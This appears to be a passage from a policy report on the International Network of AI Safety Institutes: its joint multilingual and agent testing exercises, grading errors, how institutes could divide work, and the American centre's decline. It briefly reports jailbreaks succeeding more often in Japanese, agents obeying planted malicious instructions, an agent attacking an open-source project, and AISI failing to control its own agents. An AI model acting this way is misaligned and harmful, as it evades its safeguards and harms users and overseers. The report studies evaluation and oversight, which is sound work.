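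The Network's three published joint testing exercises provide some evidence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one as of October 2026.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tests | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | comparison with known answers |
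| Multilingual exercise, February 2025: safeguards | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | an AI model, then people |
| Multilingual exercise, February 2025: hacking | UK | Mistral Large | 800 attempts at 40 tasks; 130,000 answers on a French benchmark | scores, then staff analysis of the records |
| Agent exercise, July 2025: leaks and fraud | Singapore | one closed, one open-weight | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | two AI models, and people |
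| Agent exercise, July 2025: hacking | UK | two open-weight | 119 tasks, usually ten attempts each | whether the agent found a hidden piece of text |

All these models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores are history. The reasons why institutes got different results still matter.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama in October and November 2024, with weekly meetings of their experts and some input from other members of their international network. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything new about the model.

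All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, after showing it eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but the Americans got a score of 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, and Britain's was 94.8%.

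This is a good argument for repeating an important test once, even without changing it. Singapore's staff might never have questioned their score if another team had not got a higher one on almost the same test. But the benefit came from comparing logs, since averaging the three original scores would have given 93.7% and left the error in.

The institutes also got different results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage does not answer, to see whether a model makes something up. Britain scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and America at 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake here, but the British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans told it to reason step by step and spent longer improving their prompts.

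The British and American teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but their scores were 9.4 points apart. The margins presumably covered only chance variation within each team's set-up. A minister who saw just one of the scores could not have known how much it depended on the prompt. The average of the three scores, 77.8, would also have been a poor summary. If a government wants to know what a model can do at its best, the American score is closer, because the American team tried harder to elicit the model's best performance.

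Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were always in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that working with native speakers might make such tests fairer.

### The multilingual exercise

Three months later the Network tried this. Singapore's institute ran Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Institutes from Japan, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea helped translate more than 6,000 prompts or grade the answers, and Australia and Japan also ran their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Some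 languages were tested with only part of the set.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores. On privacy, though, they scored lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

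Some gaps were much larger than the averages. In the Japanese institute's run, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. A country that tested the first model only in English would have seriously underestimated how easily Japanese speakers could get past the model's protections.

The exercise also tested whether an AI model could replace human graders. The model's grades differed from the human grades on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Usually the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader model had accepted the answer because of the warning.

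Japan's institute counted these errors in 400 answers from each model. People judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the grader had accepted 40 of them. For the other model, it had accepted 19 of 30. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. Because the errors all go in one direction, repeating the test at more institutes would not cancel them out. If ten institutes had used this grader on these answers without human checks, they would have agreed with each other, but each would have reported only about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and just over a third of the second's.

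Human graders disagreed too. For one pair of very similar answers about how an agent might disable copyright protection, the English grader thought the answer too vague to act on, and the French grader thought it detailed enough. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. But Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to disagreements between graders.

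The human check was not fully independent either, because the human graders could see which model had written an answer and what the grader model had decided. Japan's team recommended hiding both in future. With blind grading, people might have disagreed with the grader model even more often.

Before the hacking tests, which Britain led, the institutes agreed on prompts and software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results. But agreeing on prompts also kept them from discovering, as the pilot's teams had, how much the choice of prompt mattered.

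### The agent exercise

Every member of the Network except the United States took part in the largest exercise. In the tests that Singapore led, an AI agent received a task and simulated tools, such as email or a payment service. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A third group was so vague or risky that a safe agent would have asked a question first or left something out.

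*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open-weight one 23%. The larger model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across the nine languages. Each result came from a single run of 156 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points at a pass rate of 46%. Many of the smaller gaps between languages could therefore be due to chance.

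AI graders did worse here than in the multilingual exercise. On average, one disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for details. Human graders failed the agent because it had done part of the harm, while some of the AI graders passed it because it had not finished.

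People also disagreed about what counted as harm, for example whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some graders were quicker than others to call an answer impossible to classify. Canada's team reports that the closed model passed 57.1% of the time in English, while France's team reports 60%, perhaps because they counted unclassifiable answers differently.

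Canada's work on Farsi shows what a tester who knows the language can add. On tasks about leaking information, the smaller model scored 8 points safer in Farsi than in English. After studying what the agents had done, the Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi. Its tools failed more often, and it often left harmful tasks half finished. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that Farsi speakers faced less risk.

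Other members varied the test. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one. France rewrote the instructions for the AI grader and tried them on another model. South Korea found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, with one exception, and that changing the randomness of the output made no significant difference.

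In the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave the same two models puzzles and changed settings such as the available tools and the amount of text an agent could process. Most changes had little effect. Doubling the text limit, for instance, produced almost no extra successes.

Some of the puzzles were faulty. One told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Every institute that used the puzzle unchanged would have had the same error, so running it in more countries would not have revealed the problem by itself. The analysts found it by reading what the agents had done. A keyword search found signs of similar technical trouble in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's.

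The finished report itself swaps the results for two models in its list of main findings. The detailed results show that Model E got worse as its output became more random, while Model F was barely affected. The list says the opposite, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. The names of nine members on a report therefore don't guarantee that all nine institutes checked it.

### How much each extra test reduces the error

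To calculate the value of another test, suppose that *n* institutes estimate the same quantity, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. Each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ. The errors of any two institutes have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

To find the variance of the average, add the *n* separate variances, each σ², to the *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of institutes, each ρσ², and divide by *n*². The square root of the result is the typical error of the average:

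σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

With σ at 10 percentage points, the formula gives these errors:

| Number of tests | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| no limit | 0 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

If one test has an error of 10 points, averaging four independent tests cuts it to 5. If the tests' errors correlate at 0.7, averaging four cuts it only to 8.8, and averaging ten to 8.5. No number of these correlated tests can bring the error below about 8.4, so two independent tests, with an error of 7.1, are more accurate.

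Institutes that share one tool, one set of prompts and one AI grader are likely to have highly correlated errors. Suppose four of them have tested a model, with a correlation of 0.7 between their errors (ρ), and their combined result has an average error of 8.8 points. A fifth institute using the same method would reduce that error only to 8.7, while one using a different method, with errors unrelated to theirs, would reduce it to about 6.7 if the two methods got equal weight. The different method could help more even if it were somewhat less accurate than the shared one.

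The values of ρ are only illustrations. The joint exercises did not measure ρ, and it is hard to measure by comparing results, because a shared error moves all the results together and makes the institutes look consistent. The hacking tests showed a similar limit when agents repeated the same tasks, with the uncertainty in their success rates falling over the first five attempts and then levelling off. Repeating a task reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a fault in the task itself.

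The exercises also included fewer independent tests than the number of members suggests. Adan and colleagues classified what each institute did in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, though published reports may leave out some of the members' work. When one institute runs a model and six others grade the answers, the grading improves but the result still depends on one set-up.

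UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first best-practice document. The document should make results easier to compare, but if every institute follows the same methods, their errors will also become more alike. Institutes could get some comparability and keep some independence by choosing their own prompts and grading rules first, and only then exchanging logs to explain differences in their results.

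### Which further institutes would add most

Testing in new languages is probably the most reliable way for another country to add knowledge. The results in Japanese, Farsi and Swahili differed from those in English in ways that English-speaking testers would have struggled to predict or explain. Adan and colleagues point out that the Network tested Telugu and Hindi, two of the languages in which the AI graders were least reliable, without an Indian member. Singapore's staff handled the Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers. India has had its own institute since 2025, so it would add more to the Network than another English-speaking member would.

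An institute with its own methods would help every country, including those whose languages the Network already covers. It might run trials with human volunteers where others use benchmarks, or study a model's internal state where others examine only its answers. New expertise would help too, because a biologist or a fraud investigator may see at once that a test doesn't cover how a real criminal would work.

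But a country can supply much of this without an institute. Australia ran tests in both the multilingual and the agent exercise before its institute opened. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, it drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the agent exercise, including its national science agency and a university. Canada's main contribution to both exercises was a few people who could read Farsi or Cantonese and understood how language models fail. The exercises are good evidence for involving more countries in testing, but weaker evidence that each needs a permanent institute.

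An eleventh institute that ran the usual English benchmarks with the usual software would add the least knowledge. Its staff would learn from the work, as Irving hopes, and could occasionally catch an error like Singapore's. But once two or three careful teams have compared their logs, other governments would learn almost nothing new from another team repeating the tests.

The evidence includes no case in which a second institute overturned a first one's published conclusion about a model. Singapore corrected its maths score before publication, and nobody's safety depended on that score. The exercises mostly used public benchmarks and aimed to improve methods, so they cannot show how often a second institute would find a danger the first had missed.

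An experiment could provide better evidence. Organisers could train ten known weaknesses into an open-weight model, such as a tendency to give dangerous instructions when asked in verse, and send it to several institutes to test without conferring. If AISI found seven of the weaknesses and the other institutes found only some of the same seven, governments would have little reason to pay for more testers of the same kind. The case for testing in many countries would be much stronger if smaller institutes found the other three.

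## How the work could be divided, and how far a country can rely on a partner

Once two or three careful teams have tested a model in the same way, the next institute would do more good by testing something else. Ten institutes could cover many more risks if they agreed who would test what than if each chose alone. But each would then depend on the others to keep doing their share. A government can silence its institute within days, and partners may need months to replace the lost work.

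Most published schemes for sharing the work date from 2024, when the Network was preparing for its first meeting and the American institute seemed likely to help lead it. To compare them, suppose a developer offers the Network a new closed model three weeks before launch.

### Dividing the work by risk

*AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, suggested that countries might divide testing by theme or by geography. *Safer together* (2024), from the nonprofit The Future Society, took up the idea of dividing it by theme. Each institute could concentrate on what it does best or what most worries its government, and use its partners' work for the rest. Institutes would then compete less for scarce money and experts.

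The developer would connect the model to perhaps four institutes. Britain might test the model's hacking skills, Japan its ability to help with biological weapons, France its tendency to evade human control and Canada its powers of persuasion, and each would send its results to all ten members. If each threat takes a dozen testers, as Stein and colleagues assumed, the Network would need 48 people to cover four threats, instead of the 480 it would need if all ten institutes tested for all four.

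Real incidents often involve several of these subjects at once. The agent that attacked an open-source project during AISI's tests in July, for example, combined hacking, persuasion and a disregard for limits. If Britain, Canada and France had each tested the model in only one subject, each might have found its score tolerable, and nobody would have tested the combination. At least one institute therefore has to assess the whole model.

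The other weakness is political. *Safer together* supported specialisation but warned that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could be very damaging, because political shifts or diplomatic tensions might end the cooperation.

### Dividing it by language or region

If institutes divided the work geographically, Singapore would test the new model in Malay and Mandarin, Kenya in Swahili and Japan in Japanese, all at the same time. Three weeks might be enough if they had translated the prompts in advance. In the Network's joint exercises, safeguards often worked differently in other languages than in English, which supports this approach.

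Countries without an institute could take part through a regional one. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested that it might be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to join the Network. *Safer together* pointed to the EU's membership as a model for other groups of countries.

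Dividing the work by language leaves the most expensive tests unassigned, however, because a hacking test gives much the same result in Nairobi as in London. It also leaves gaps where the Network has no suitable member. No member has Hindi or Arabic as an official language, for example. And a shared language doesn't guarantee local knowledge. A tester in Paris can read a scam message aimed at people in Senegal without knowing which payment services Senegalese fraudsters exploit.

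### Dividing it by function

Institutes could also split the stages of the work. *Safer together* gave the example of some institutes handling incidents while others ran technical tests. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed nine functions, from researching safety tools to investigating breaches of domestic rules, and found that most members planned to do the same seven. CSIS thought it was too early to assign duties, but suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes could do more of the work at first, while countries such as Kenya and Australia made more specialised contributions.

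In the example, one institute would have developed a test months earlier, a second would run it on the new model before launch, and a third would collect incident reports afterwards. The third institute would be an improvement on present arrangements. When OpenAI admitted in September that its agent had taken data from an Australian government website, such an institute could have told all the other members what to look for in their own systems.

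One or two institutes could also lead work on standards. Adan and colleagues noted that the Network does not set formal standards, but they thought it could build agreement faster than standards bodies, which would later adopt the results. They wanted it to start with safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out what protections they will add as their models become more capable. Institutes could test whether a protection reduces a risk and work out how to check that a company has kept its promises. Adan and colleagues would leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that depends more on values than on evidence.

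These functions are hard to divide because they support one another. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, told CSIS that research, testing and guidance should form a "virtuous" cycle. An institute that only writes standards would gradually lose the experience that Geoffrey Irving thinks institutes should get from doing research, and it might recommend tests that nobody can run well. Incident work is also hard to hand over completely, because only a country's own government can decide what to shut down during an attack on one of its hospitals.

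### Accepting one institute's results

Most countries would spend the least by letting one institute test the model and accepting its findings. *Safer together* calls this mutual recognition. A test by one member would give a model credibility across the Network, so governments wouldn't have to repeat the work and developers wouldn't face the same costs again. In the example, the developer would deal only with Britain's AISI, and other institutes would read its report and add a few local tests.

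How much they could accept would depend on how much AISI could tell them. Adan and colleagues thought that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew the results would be shared with other countries, and that governments might refuse to share results with national security implications, such as a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. Adan and colleagues suggested sharing methods for the most sensitive tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Kenya might then learn that a model had passed, but not how hard the testers had tried to make it fail.

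*AI Safety Institutes* adds that differences in legal mandates can limit what institutes share. The EU's AI Office can fine developers but AISI can't, so a developer that disclosed a fault to AISI in confidence would have good reason to object if AISI sent the details to the AI Office.

Canada's institute proposed a compromise in a paper for the Network in July 2026. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil the test, such as questions about biological weapons. That rule is sensible for public reports, but a government that plans to base its defences on the result needs to see some of the withheld material, or at least send someone cleared to read it.

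Other institutes would also adopt a lead institute's mistakes. If the other members had accepted Singapore's faulty maths score in the Network's pilot, nobody would have looked for the error.

Governments can reduce this dependence by using a partner's test results but deciding for themselves whether a model is safe enough. CSIS argued for common definitions so that countries could demand different levels of safety on the same scale, as they do for cars and aircraft, and developers would not have to satisfy ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. Suppose AISI reported that a model had completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Germany might decide that this was too dangerous for its power companies, and Singapore might not. Neither would need to repeat the test, provided both knew how AISI had run it.

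### Who would lead the Network

Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership, with different rights for each.

| Level | Who would belong | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | countries with an established institute | vote, lead working groups, use everything the Network shares |
| Associate | countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | join working groups, use some shared material, attend decisions without a vote |
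| Observer | other countries, international bodies, universities, companies | give expert advice in particular groups |

A small secretariat would have a few permanent places, probably for Britain and the United States, and perhaps one to three that rotated among the other core members. Chinese universities or individual researchers could join as associates or observers if the American government and its allies would not accept the Chinese government. Companies would only be observers, to limit their influence over the people who test their models.

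In our example, the core members would decide who tested the new model, and associates might help test it in their own languages. This would keep decisions quick and restrict sensitive material to institutes with good security. But a country could have millions of users and no vote on how to test the model.

CSIS preferred to give members that contributed more time, money and expertise a greater say in leadership. It expected this to favour the United States and Britain, and it wanted the United States to lead, partly because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies. Microsoft, one of those companies, supported CSIS's report financially. *Safer together* compared three kinds of secretariat without choosing one. A rotating secretariat would share influence but lose experience at each handover. A permanent one in a single country would be steadier, though other members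 might suspect it of favouring its host. One inside the UN or the OECD would reach countries without institutes, but it might respond slowly and pay less attention to frontier models.

Two years later, a permanent American place looks like a mistake, given what has happened to the American centre. CSIS's rule would have worked better, because a member that stopped contributing would also have lost influence. It would still give Kenya little say, because Kenya can't match British or American spending, so some rotating places would be worth adding.

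### What governments have adopted

Governments have adopted only small parts of these schemes. Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI listed all ten members without separate levels. Members divide work one project at a time. In the joint exercises, Singapore led most of the language tests and Britain led the hacking tests.

At their meeting in Seoul in July, three members published answers to open questions. Canada wrote about what to share, Singapore about testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them, and France about priorities for testers with little money or time. France's advice, which suits small institutes well, is to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to begin with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

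Under this loose arrangement, no member has taken lasting responsibility for testing AI models for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks on behalf of the others. That makes a departing member easier to replace than it would be under a permanent division by risk. If France left the Network, its paper would still be available and another member could take up the question.

Pairs of governments have gone further, and Britain is a party to most of the main agreements.

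| Partners | Date | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US | April 2024 | test models jointly; share research and access to models; exchange staff |
| UK and Australia | May 2026 | share information on frontier models; research new risks; develop good testing practice; allow staff exchanges |
| UK and Germany | June 2026 | work together on research, testing and standards; help each other's institutes develop |
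| Canada and South Korea | July 2026 | exchange information on methods, tools and evaluations; support common standards |
| UK and Canada (renewed) | October 2026 | work on common standards; share sensitive reports; explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests |

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes the broadest of these agreements, since it covered access to the models themselves. The Australian agreement is narrower. *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from DSIT, then Britain's science and technology department, mentions shared findings and joint research but no shared access to unreleased models. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), so Britain was agreeing to work with a body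 that had little to offer yet.

The German agreement came in the same month as Germany's decision to found an institute. According to the text from the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, it involves the German ministries for digital affairs and the interior as well as the institute. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* adds that the two governments want to develop international standards for increasingly powerful systems. Germany probably gets most of the benefit for now, because it can draw on Britain's experience. In time, Britain can gain a second serious institute nearby.

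Canada's agreements are more specific about methods. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026) says that the two institutes will consult regularly and explore better tools for testing models from development through to use. The wording of the renewed agreement with Britain, announced on 13 October in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), comes closest to recognition. The two governments want compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), but this falls short of accepting each other's test results. They also plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, to which most members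 of the Network do not belong.

According to ARY News, Liz Kendall said in April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" including France, Germany and Canada, and insisted that this would not weaken its relationship with the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. They also note that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. Britain's partners are lucky to have such a capable institute at the centre, but if AISI got into trouble, many of them could lose their best source of evidence at once.

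### The American centre after 2024

The American institute is the best test so far of relying on a partner. It hosted the Network's first meeting, and both CSIS and Adan and colleagues expected it to help lead the Network. Its mission began to change when it was first renamed, in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre would now assess threats from foreign AI and help to resist what the administration saw as overreach by foreign regulators. Those regulators presumably include the EU's AI Office, a fellow member of the Network.

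The centre continued to publish useful evidence for a time. In autumn 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

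A Malaysian official choosing between DeepSeek and an American model would want to know this. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the release to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and American models are also foreign to Malaysia. The centre had also built some of the benchmarks privately, so outsiders could not repeat the whole comparison. Still, the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss on political grounds. A sensible partner would run a few hundred of its own malicious requests through the same models, which would be cheap because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

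The centre's position became much less stable in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer says some attributed the decision to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the head of NIST has since filled in. A government technology loan raised the centre's funding this year from the usual $10 million to about $15 million.

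In June, about a week after President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the centre kept testing models and advising other agencies. The American government therefore still had the centre's evidence, which public readers no longer received.

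Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, the Associated Press reported. That month five Democratic senators separately asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the White House had by then written the voluntary testing framework required by the June order, but had not said publicly what it contained or when companies would start using it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later refused to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit. A foreign government that wanted to rely on American tests would not know what rules they followed.

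In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or play down findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The hopeful view has some merit, because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the June export controls, and direct access to the president's staff could make them matter more. Britain offers a partial precedent. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer points out, and AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Yet in July AISI published an account of its failure to control its own agents, and in December it published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra. An institute close to a leader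 can produce useful public evidence if it can still publish. The American centre has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing, and the extra money is still mostly a proposal in Congress.

### What partners lost

Partners lost a public second opinion on frontier models from the government with the closest ties to the companies that develop them. If AISI had misjudged a model in July 2026, there would have been no new American report to reveal the error. This matters most for countries such as Kenya and Singapore, which are outside the Five Eyes and have less private access to American findings. Britain, Canada and Australia may still receive some of those findings in confidence.

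The loss may be smaller than the centre's position suggests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately, but foreign institutes could not have used those. All the other members of the Network also carried out the agent exercise of July 2025 without the Americans.

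The centre's published methods have lasted better than its supply of results. UK AISI acknowledges that the Network's first guide to good testing practice builds on guidance from NIST, the centre's parent agency. An institute in Seoul can keep using that guidance whatever happens in Washington. But a partner's findings about the latest model soon go out of date, so a country that relies on them needs a new report every few months.

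### Why critical risks need two institutes

An example shows how many extra testers a backup requires. Five imaginary institutes, A to E, share four risks, and each risk takes a team of 12 testers. In the plan that needs the fewest testers, A to D each cover one risk and E writes standards. In the other plan, two institutes cover each of the three most critical risks. In both plans, A later withdraws.

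| Risk | One institute per risk | After A withdraws | Two for critical risks | After A withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A | nobody | A and E | E |
| Biological weapons | B | B | A and B | B |
| Loss of human control | C | C | B and C | B and C |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | D | D | D | D |
| Total testers | 48 | 36 | 84 | 60 |

If the institute that tests for hacking leaves, the cheapest plan has nobody to do that work. A replacement team would have to hire specialists and build test networks, which could easily take longer than the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. Under the second plan, E keeps testing for hacking alone while the others find it a new partner. Whichever single institute leaves, the second plan still has at least one institute testing for each of the three critical risks.

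Suppose there are three critical risks, and each institute has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the others. If one institute tests for each risk, the chance that at least one risk loses its only tester is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two institutes test for each risk, both would have to stop for that risk to go untested. The chance of that is 1% for each risk (0.1 × 0.1), and just under 3% for at least one of the three.

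The second plan takes 75% more testers. It's probably worth the money for biological weapons, where a few months without testing could coincide with the release of a dangerous model. It's harder to justify for emotional dependence on chatbots, a harm that builds up more slowly and that health researchers can study without an institute. If D withdrew, the others could take time to choose a replacement.

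The second institute could also provide backup with four people on a risk instead of twelve. They would repeat part of the main institute's tests every few months and store a working copy of the rest. Three such teams would bring the total to 60 testers rather than 84. They could not replace a full team immediately, but they would know how the tests worked and could train new colleagues. They would also find some of the main institute's mistakes while it was still running.

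The 3% figure holds only if the institutes stop for unrelated reasons. But one decision could stop several of them at once, because nearly all leading closed models are American. If there is also a 5% yearly chance that the US government bars every foreign institute from unreleased models, the chance that at least one critical risk loses early testing rises to about 8%. Adding more foreign institutes could not bring it below 5%. AISI's brief loss of access in September shows that such a decision is a real possibility.

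A good backup therefore needs a different way of getting models, as well as different staff. In this respect, the EU's AI Office would be a better partner for AISI than another institute that relies on the same companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Office has legal powers to obtain models, though it may get them too late for an early warning. An institute that specialises in open-weight models would also be a useful backup, since it could continue even if every American developer stopped cooperating.

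### What to ask of a partner

A country that plans to rely on another's tests could ask for three protections in the agreement: six months' notice before the partner stops testing a risk, a copy of the test materials held by a second institute, and enough records from each test to check a sample of the results. The British announcements about Australia and Canada mention none of these terms.

Such promises would be worth having, even though a memorandum can't bind a government that changes its mind. If the government broke them, a partner could still use a copy it had already stored, but it might not get the agreed notice. AISI might reasonably resist handing over its hardest tests, since sharing them widely can spoil them. It could start by sharing one set of tests with one trusted institute, perhaps in Germany, which will want its own hacking tests anyway.

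The need for backups also affects what a small institute should test. The imaginary institute with 25 technical staff left biological weapons entirely to its large partner, which made sense as long as that partner kept working. If no other institute covered the subject, the small one might do more for its own country and for the Network by putting four people on it than by adding another local test. Small institutes could divide these backup duties, each following a different critical risk.

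## How evidence from several institutes could be combined for policymakers

If institutes divide the work, evidence about a new model will end up in several places. Britain might hold the results of hacking tests, Singapore the results of tests in Malay, and a nonprofit such as Apollo Research the results of tests for deception. A minister deciding whether to warn hospitals needs a single account of all the results. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that policymakers should get the evidence from all the institutes and nonprofits "appropriately integrated together", but he did not say how.

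Somebody would have to decide what information the institutes may share with each other, make their results comparable, combine them using a method that suits the question, and give policymakers the answer before the tested model is out of date. Institutes and researchers have written a good deal about sharing and comparability, but much less about how to combine results.

### What institutes can tell each other

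Thurnherr proposes a way for the British and American institutes, which had the most to share in 2024, to sort information into three tiers. An institute first asks whether sharing an item would build trust, capacity or agreement among its partners. If so, it asks whether the item contains a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could help rival developers, endanger national security or make misuse easier. Items that raise neither worry are "no brainers", items that clearly raise either one are "high trust", and uncertain cases are in a "gray area".

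| Tier | Examples | Main benefit of sharing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by default | evaluation standards; software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on building an institute | partners become competent sooner | small |
| Decide case by case | detailed test methods; early research; risk forecasts; test results for models already released | partners can check and extend the work | attackers learn a method; a developer objects |
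| Share only with trusted partners | test results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights; reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | early warning | leaks to competitors or hostile states; developers stop cooperating |

Institutes have reasons to be cautious about sharing evidence. A company that learned its secrets had been shared with ten governments might give its own government's institute less information next time. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. Test methods are sensitive because finding a dangerous ability often requires techniques that bring it out, and a criminal could use the same techniques. Even a result alone can help a rival by showing which line of research is worth pursuing.

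Thurnherr argues that developers also gain when institutes share. If institutes agree on how to test, companies face fewer conflicting demands, and countries are less able to attract developers by requiring little of them. Partners that receive early results can build on them. She also warns that a strategy is harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it, which is a reason to label early work as provisional.

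Under this scheme, an account that includes every institute will tend to arrive after the best moment for a warning, unless developers agree in advance that named partners may see early results. Suppose AISI finds, three weeks before launch, that a model can plan attacks on water companies. Until launch the finding is in the highest tier, so AISI might tell Canada but not Kenya. On launch day it moves to the middle tier and AISI could consider telling everyone, but by then attackers can use the model too.

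Thurnherr expected her scheme to need frequent revision, and part of it is now out of date. She assumed that Britain and the United States would both be deciding what to give others, but in September 2026 Britain was itself waiting for access to Mythos 5.1. Her categories are also broad, as she acknowledges. Evaluation results include both a model's score in school mathematics and its score in designing pathogens, although an institute would need much less caution to publish the mathematics score.

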